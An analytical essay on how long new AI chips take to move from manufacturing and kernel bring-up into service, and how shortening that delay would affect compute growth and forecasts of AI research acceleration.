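The largest measured speedup is in preparing masks. Wang notes that NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys reported running some mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Up Computational Lithography With The Power And Parallelism Of GPUs* reports that a complete set of calculations ran more than 15 times faster, finishing in under a day instead of several. Most of this gain comes from replacing CPUs with GPUs, although engineers are also adding machine learning. The speedup can save days each time engineers repeat the calculations, but it doesn't make the machines that print the wafers run faster.

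Factories have also reported small gains from AI in their daily operations. Wang cites a 2026 McKinsey analysis that associates AI with 3–5% more output from equipment in selected uses. In the invented order above, 5% more output from the whole factory saves one week out of 46, but a gain on a machine that wasn't holding up the others saves no time.

AI may be able to shorten production testing too. The chipmaker NXP studied products that each go through 41 to 164 tests and found that it might be able to drop 42–74% of the tests for some products. But the tests differ in length, so dropping half of them may not halve the testing time. The study was also exploratory. A test that seems redundant on thousands of chips may be the only one that catches a rare defect, and without that test the customer would find the defect instead.

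Most of the other ideas are still proposals:

- **Yield analysis.** Foundries process a qualification wafer for every ten or so wafers to check that nothing has drifted, according to an interview published by SEMI, an industry association. A model trained on design data and a few measurements could predict the rest, which would save some of those wafers. The interview gives no measured saving.
- **Fault diagnosis.** An agent could search the logs of a failing rack and suggest whether a chip, a cable or the firmware is to blame. This might have saved weeks on Blackwell's connection problems. It would have helped less with the leaks, because suppliers still had to design, make and fit better parts.
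- **Test scheduling.** AI could decide which tests to run first on scarce samples, so that engineers find the faults most likely to need a respin early. Wang expects this to help bring-up and reliability testing, but gives no results from a real launch.
- **Installation planning.** AI could update the plan whenever a delivery slips and move crews to sites that are ready. Meta already did much of this with an ordinary project-management tool, so the extra benefit of AI may be small.

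Fault diagnosis looks the most promising of these for shortening the time after delivery, because it is used on racks and in joint testing, where saving a week often brings the launch forward by a week. Confirming this would require records from a launch showing how long engineers took to find each fault with and without the agent.

### Whether faster software would speed up the rest

In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* (2025), Negele concludes that firms could probably take a GPU from tape-out to mass production faster if they were willing to spend more than currently makes economic sense. The analysis, which is limited to existing manufacturing technology, describes each step, estimates its duration and lists ways to accelerate it.

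Negele calls this route "new product introduction". Meta (2025) uses the same name for everything from the first concept to the start of mass production, so durations reported under that name may cover very different work.

The table shows what extra money could buy at each step, based on the durations and causes described above.

| Step | Published duration | What mainly sets it | What more money could buy |
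|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 2–3 months | Computing and repeated checks | More and faster computers |
| Wafers | 12–20 weeks per batch, plus the queue | Physics and queues | A place nearer the front |
| Packaging with memory | About 6 weeks for an ordinary chip | Scarce capacity and low yield | Capacity and memory reserved early |
| Reliability trials | 6 months in Microsoft's cooling trial | Caution and slow wear | More machines on test |
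| Racks | About 3 months of delay for Blackwell | Faults in new designs | More prototypes, built earlier |
| Network, cooling and power | Rarely published | Preparation of the building | Buildings finished before the chips arrive |

Software affects whether this spending is worthwhile. Suppose an operator has ordered 100,000 accelerators that can each earn $2 an hour, or about $34 million a week in total. The operator could pay $60 million for priority and receive the chips three weeks sooner. If it retires them on the same date either way, the three extra weeks earn about $101 million, so the payment is worthwhile.

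But if the kernels aren't ready during those three weeks, the chips will sit idle and the operator will have wasted $60 million. An AI system that finishes the kernels early makes the payment worthwhile. Faster kernel development can therefore shorten manufacturing indirectly, by giving companies a reason to pay for faster production.

The supplier's incentive to avoid delays may be weaker than the operator's. NVIDIA wrote down $908 million in the quarter that ended in July 2024, mainly for failed Blackwell parts, according to The Next Platform. That was about three days of sales for its data-centre business, which brought in $26.3 billion that quarter. Customers were still buying every Hopper chip they could get, so a late Blackwell cost NVIDIA only the difference between the two products' profits. NVIDIA therefore had less reason than its sales figures suggest to spend another billion dollars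 on launching a week earlier. A laboratory that needs Blackwell to train its next model could lose much more from the same delay. This may be one reason why firms don't yet spend as much on speed as Negele thinks they could.

Priority also helps one customer by making another wait. AI companies can outbid makers of phones and laptops for advanced wafers, because AI used only about an eighth of the supply in 2025. But in packaging and memory, most of the other bidders are also AI companies. If they all have their software ready early and pay for priority, prices rise and the total number of accelerators stays about the same.

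Only new capacity fixes that, and Ning and colleagues put the construction time of a new foundry at three to four years. Converting an existing packaging line is probably quicker, as TSMC's switch to CoWoS-L suggests, but the old line can't be used during the conversion. A company that expects AI to finish its kernels on time can order capacity earlier, with less risk of leaving it idle. But an entirely new foundry for a chip that launches in 2028 would have had to start construction in 2024 or 2025, before most of the AI systems that will write the chip's kernels existed.

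## Putting a shorter gap into a forecast of AI progress

If AI brings chips into use sooner, AI developers have more computing power to build better AI, which may bring the next chips into use sooner still. Forecasters who include this compute feedback loop need to know how much computing power the saved months add, and whether the gain comes once or with every generation of chips.

### Three feedback loops and their lags

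*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. Each loop has a lag, which is the time before one improvement can help produce the next.

| Loop | What AI does | Lag | Main cause of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | improves training methods, data and other software | about 3 months | training a new leading model |
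| Chip technology | designs better chips and better ways to make them | many months | fitting new technology into factories and making a stock of chips |
| Chip production | builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | years | building the factories |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the software loop first, then chip engineering, then chip production. AI companies can themselves generate the data needed to automate software work. Chip engineering is harder to automate because chip engineers work outside AI companies, pass on much of their knowledge in person and have to run physical experiments. Automating chip production also requires advanced robots.

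Chip design belongs to the chip technology loop, so it brings no gain until a factory has made the new chips in large numbers. Davidson and colleagues say a factory can start making a new design within weeks. But NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so they estimate making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year. AI companies could shorten the wait by giving frontier training a larger share of the new chips.

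Kernel tuning is part of two loops. On chips already installed, it belongs to the software loop and its benefit is immediate, as when AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. On a new chip, it is one of the last steps in the chip technology loop. Davidson and colleagues don't list bring-up as a cause of that loop's lag, but they note that algorithms adapted to new hardware have some of the longest lags in software.

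Even with a short lag, progress accelerates only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, so that each doubling comes sooner than the last. For software, Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 doublings per doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. For hardware, each historical doubling of research inputs brought about five doublings in computing power per dollar. They expect a lower figure when AI supplies only the thinking and chips get closer to physical limits. The chip technology loop may therefore gain more from each turn than the software loop, but each turn takes longer. AI-assisted design and faster bring-up could both shorten that time.

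### A one-off gain in usable compute

Usable compute here means the computing power of the chips in service. Let *C*(*t*) be the computing power of all chips delivered by time *t*, measured in years, and let *L* be the delay between delivery and use. Then usable compute is

*U*(*t*) = *C*(*t* − *L*)

If *C* grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and *L* falls by three months, then from then on usable compute is 2.5<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 1.26, times what it would have been. Its growth rate doesn't change, because the same chips enter service in the same order, three months sooner.

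The 2.5-fold figure comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Juniewicz and You (2026) estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

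A later Epoch estimate, published on 18 November, gives almost the same answer. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year. Juniewicz and You count only each quarter's new chips, while Li counts all chips sold so far. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the two growth rates converge.

Other estimates differ more. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world total, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that global growth will slow from around 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of capacity in EUV lithography,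 the process that prints the finest patterns on a chip.

| Growth in compute per year | Where the figure comes from | Gain if every chip enters service three months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | 41% |
| 3.3 times | Emberson, world total since 2022 | 35% |
| 2.6 times | Li, world total over a year | 27% |
| 2.5 times | Juniewicz and You, new chips since 2024 | 26% |
| 2.2 times | Europe 2031, world total now | 22% |
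| 1.25 times | Europe 2031, world total by 2031 | 6% |

Three months are worth much less when compute grows slowly, because fewer chips arrive in any three months.

All of Epoch's figures leave out the delay between delivery and production. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, the group multiplies the number of chips by the peak rate at which each can do 8-bit arithmetic. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips therefore count as 2.3 million H100s even if they have not been installed. Forecasters who use these figures have to adjust for the delay and for kernels that don't reach the peak rate.

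### From extra compute to earlier milestones

A 26% gain in compute brings AI milestones forward by less than three months, because software is improving too. Forecasters often combine compute and software as effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more chips. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, it grows by 26% in about five weeks, so a milestone that depends on it would arrive about five weeks sooner.

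If AI progress is now twice as fast, the same gain is worth only about two and a half weeks. Extra compute also lets researchers run more experiments and so improve software faster, which this calculation leaves out. If progress depended on compute alone, milestones could come as much as three months sooner.

### Why 26% is a maximum

Getting the whole 26% requires every chip to enter service three months sooner, including those delivered late in a production ramp. Faster kernel writing can't do that, because it only helps chips that arrive before the software is ready. Suppose a supplier delivers 10,000 chips of a new type each month for a year, and the software is ready after four months. The first 40,000 chips wait for the software, but the other 80,000 go straight into service.

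Suppose AI has the software ready after one month. The operator gains 75,000 chip-months of use, about a fifth of the 360,000 it would gain if all 120,000 chips started three months sooner. From the fourth month on, the fleet is the same size as it would have been without the faster software. Faster kernel writing therefore adds compute only temporarily, at the start of each generation, when the fewest chips have arrived. A lasting gain requires faster manufacturing or installation for the whole fleet.

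A shorter gap often applies to only some chips. If 40% of the world's new chips entered service three months sooner and the rest did not, usable compute would rise by about 10%.

### A faster cycle

Growth itself speeds up if each cycle of designing and deploying a chip takes less time and still brings the same gain. If each cycle multiplies compute by *G* and lasts *T* years, compute grows at the rate

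ln(*G*) / *T*

Cutting the cycle from 24 months to 21 multiplies this rate by 24/21, an increase of about 14%. Compute that grew 2.5 times a year would instead grow 2.85 times a year, and its doubling time would fall from about 9.1 months to 7.9.

The table compares the two effects, each as a multiple of what usable compute would otherwise have been.

| Years after the change | Every chip in service three months sooner | Every cycle three months shorter |
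|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| 7 | 1.26 | 2.50 |

After 21 months, when the first shorter cycle ends, the company is three months ahead whether it made a one-off gain or has a faster cycle. At the end of the second cycle, it is six months ahead if the cycle is faster and still three months ahead if the gain was one-off. A forecaster who mistakes a one-off gain for a faster cycle will therefore be slightly wrong about 2028 and much further off about 2033.

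The 14% depends on three assumptions that often fail.

A company that deploys each chip sooner gains time once, but to grow faster it would have to start new chips more often. This is because companies usually work on several generations at once. OpenAI, for example, was preparing Jalapeño's successor for tape-out before it had deployed Jalapeño. Suppose a company starts a new chip every 12 months and deploys each one 24 months after starting it. If it cuts the 24 months to 21, one chip arrives nine months after the one before it. Later chips arrive every 12 months again, each three months earlier than it would have otherwise.

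**Each cycle has to bring the same gain.** Part of the improvement in a new chip comes from better factory processes and memory, which arrive on their suppliers' schedules. A team that finishes in 21 months may have only 21 months' worth of these improvements to use. Its chips would be more up to date at launch but would not improve any faster from year to year.

Most of the growth in OpenAI's computing power seems to come from more chips rather than better ones. Epoch estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and that better hardware raised the growth in computing power to about fourfold a year. Better hardware therefore multiplied computing power by about 1.33 a year. If a shorter cycle speeds up only this part, OpenAI's computing power grows 4.17 times a year instead of 4. That raises the growth rate by 3%, compared with 14% if all the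 growth came from better chips.

Google's TPU shipments also gained more computing power from the larger number of chips than from better chips, even in a quarter when Google was switching to a stronger chip. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful.

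### When factories or power set the limit

Both calculations also assume that someone can make, power and pay for the chips. When packaging is the bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports it was in 2025, a new design that is ready three months early must replace an older chip on the packaging line, so the operator gains only the difference between the two chips. Faster bring-up still helps if delivered chips are waiting for software.

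A shortage of power can remove the gain entirely, because chips that are ready in March can't run if the building gets its electricity in June. If the building has power but is full, the operator can replace old chips with new ones. New chips that do 1.5 times as much work per watt then raise the output of those racks by 50%, which adds much less computing than putting them in empty racks.

Power is now a common constraint. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, considers access to power, transmission and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as advances in models and chips. Money may also become a limit. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Companies that depend on loans and leases can't bring every purchase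 forward just because the software is ready. The ways to speed up manufacturing that Negele describes also cost money.

When these limits keep an operator from getting more chips or power, it can increase its compute only by getting better chips or making better use of the ones it has. Growth will be slower, but chip design and kernel tuning will account for more of it. If Europe 2031 is right that growth will slow to 1.25 times a year, and all of that growth comes from better chips, a 14% faster cycle would raise it to 1.29 times a year.

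### What the saved months are worth to different forecasters

Forecasters disagree about how much AI progress depends on compute, so they should also disagree about how much three months of it are worth.

Some expect software improvements alone to drive rapid acceleration. Their best new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems and had unusually deep access to the company, concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), one of METR's central conclusions was that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

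Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the plausible cause must be AI doing AI research rather than growth in compute.

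If Cotra's extrapolation is right, AI-assisted chip design will hardly affect the outcome. A chip project that starts in December 2026 and takes 24 months delivers nothing until December 2028. Only kernel tuning on installed chips and faster bring-up of chips already in the factory could add compute in time.

The evidence for a twofold speedup is serious but hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Epoch thinks Anthropic's compute was probably growing even faster than OpenAI's in 2025, and an outsider can't tell how much of the faster progress came from that growth.

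Others expect compute to limit the acceleration, because researchers still have to test their ideas on real chips. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes this limit in its forecast of when AI will automate AI research. In the model, better AI programmers matter less and less as their experiments compete for a limited supply of chips. Progress then depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With median settings, taste alone could not keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of AI's effect on research took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster.

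The METR report has weakened the strongest versions of this view. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speedup from additional research labour rules out the severe bottlenecks that some economists expected. But experiments could still run short of compute later. Some new algorithms may also work only at a scale that nobody has yet trained, in which case software progress would slow without more chips. Davidson changed his view of compute bottlenecks only slightly after reading the report.

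Saving three months matters most when compute for experiments is scarce. Milestones would then move by closer to three months than to five weeks, and a lab with idle chips would be giving up research it couldn't do any other way. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes a related case for automating chip research, arguing that better chips would ease a compute bottleneck.

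A third group expects hardware to matter after the software loop has produced most of its gains. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give about even odds that the software loop can sustain acceleration on its own. Adding the chip technology loop raises the odds to about 75%, and adding chip production raises them to about 90%. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The three researchers also estimate that chip technology could increase effective compute about a millionfold before it reaches physical limits, and chip production another hundred-thousandfold.

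Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Model's developers, adjusted its forecast more for a longer period. In December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI taking over all of a leading company's coding, and Lifland raised this to 30%. He raised the chance of it following within three years from 43% to 60%. One of his main reasons was that the model leaves out automated hardware research and production, which have longer lead times.

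The three views conflict less than they seem to because they cover different periods. A forecast that ends in 2027 can leave out chip projects starting now. In one that runs into the 2030s, the length of the design cycle matters a good deal unless software progress has already determined the outcome. The delays in making chips could also shrink. In the fastest scenario Davidson and colleagues describe, a software explosion lasting months produces AI that can greatly shorten them.

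### What the published models leave out

Some older models represent hardware research directly. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out an earlier model by Davidson with separate production functions for hardware research, software research and the rest of the economy. A production function calculates output from inputs such as labour, capital and compute. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, also includes hardware research and makes it costly to expand compute quickly.

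More recent forecasts mostly take the growth of compute as given. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25 times a year, and divides this growth between more efficient chips and more chips. The AI Futures Model takes a projection of a leading company's compute and calculates how fast AI improves software with that compute. Its developers say they don't model the automation of hardware research or production. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also treats compute as an input, so better AI can't lead to more or better chips in its model.

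As summarised in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the methods behind the AI Futures Project's latest forecast include no term for the time between a chip's delivery and its use. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They use several simple methods that extrapolate trends such as AI's research taste, researchers' productivity and the share of tasks that AI has taken over. They also rerun the existing AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimates.

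The omission probably makes little difference to the 2027 forecast. At double the pace of progress, getting compute three months earlier would move the date by about two and a half weeks, or somewhat more if experiments are short of compute. That is small compared with the five to seven months between the forecasting methods. The simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how one treats uncertainty, while the model gives February 2027 when it has to match only the 1.7-fold speedup.

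The forecasters' views have also changed by far more than that. Less than three months before the November update, the chance of a speedup this large by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. A forecaster with limited time would therefore gain more from studying how fast AI is improving software, and can treat bring-up as a small correction.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the main coding milestone in the August version of the AI Futures Model by the effective compute it requires. To test the effect of faster bring-up, one can shift the projected compute from the affected chips earlier by the months saved and see how far the milestone moves. For a faster design cycle, one has to raise the growth rate of compute instead, starting when the first chips from the shorter cycle enter service. If the compute projection already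 assumes prompt deployment, no correction is needed.

### Common errors

When tasks run in sequence, the length of the cycle is the sum of their durations, so the speedups of separate tasks can't be multiplied together. Suppose a 24-month cycle has 12 months of design, 6 of manufacturing, 3 of kernel work and 3 of qualification and installation, all in sequence. If AI makes design twice as fast and kernel work ten times as fast, the cycle takes 6 + 6 + 0.3 + 3 = 15.3 months, a speedup of 1.57. Multiplying the two speedups would give a 20-fold speedup and a cycle of about five weeks, which is less time than the factory needs for one batch of wafers. If some of the tasks run in parallel, only savings on the critical path shorten the cycle.

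Some quantities should be multiplied. A fleet's output is the number of chips times each chip's peak speed times the share of that peak the software achieves. If an operator installs 1.5 times as many chips and each does 1.2 times as much work, the fleet's output is 1.8 times as high.

Another error is to count a kernel gain as both software and hardware progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If better kernels let a fleet do 10% more work, effective compute rises by 10%, but a forecaster who applies the gain to both factors gets 21%. Kernel gains belong under software if the forecast measures hardware with Epoch's peak figures, but a hardware figure based on the fleet's measured output already includes them.

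Measures of overall AI progress can lead to the same mistake. If faster kernels helped Anthropic train better models, METR's twofold speedup already includes their effect, and multiplying it by the kernel speedup would count that effect twice. Li's growth figures for AI chips also overlap. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times and capacity for 8-bit arithmetic 2.6 times, but both figures describe the same chips. The first also reflects memory and communication between chips. A forecaster should use the figure that fits the work being forecast.

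The most serious error in a long forecast is to count a one-off saving every year. If a three-month saving multiplies usable compute by 1.26, applying it four years in a row multiplies compute by 2.5, which implies cutting 12 months from the delay. Meta's Grand Teton took only four months to go from general availability to production, so its delay could not have been cut by 12 months.

Kernel gains run out too, because the hardware limits performance. Raising a fleet from 60% to 100% of that limit is worth about seven months of growth at 2.5 times a year. The next chip will arrive with poorly tuned kernels, and AI can tune those as well, but this only brings the new chip up to the standard of the old one. If an operator gets every generation to 80% of its limit, its efficiency stays constant. This is valuable, and AI may be the cheapest way to do it, but it doesn't increase the growth rate.
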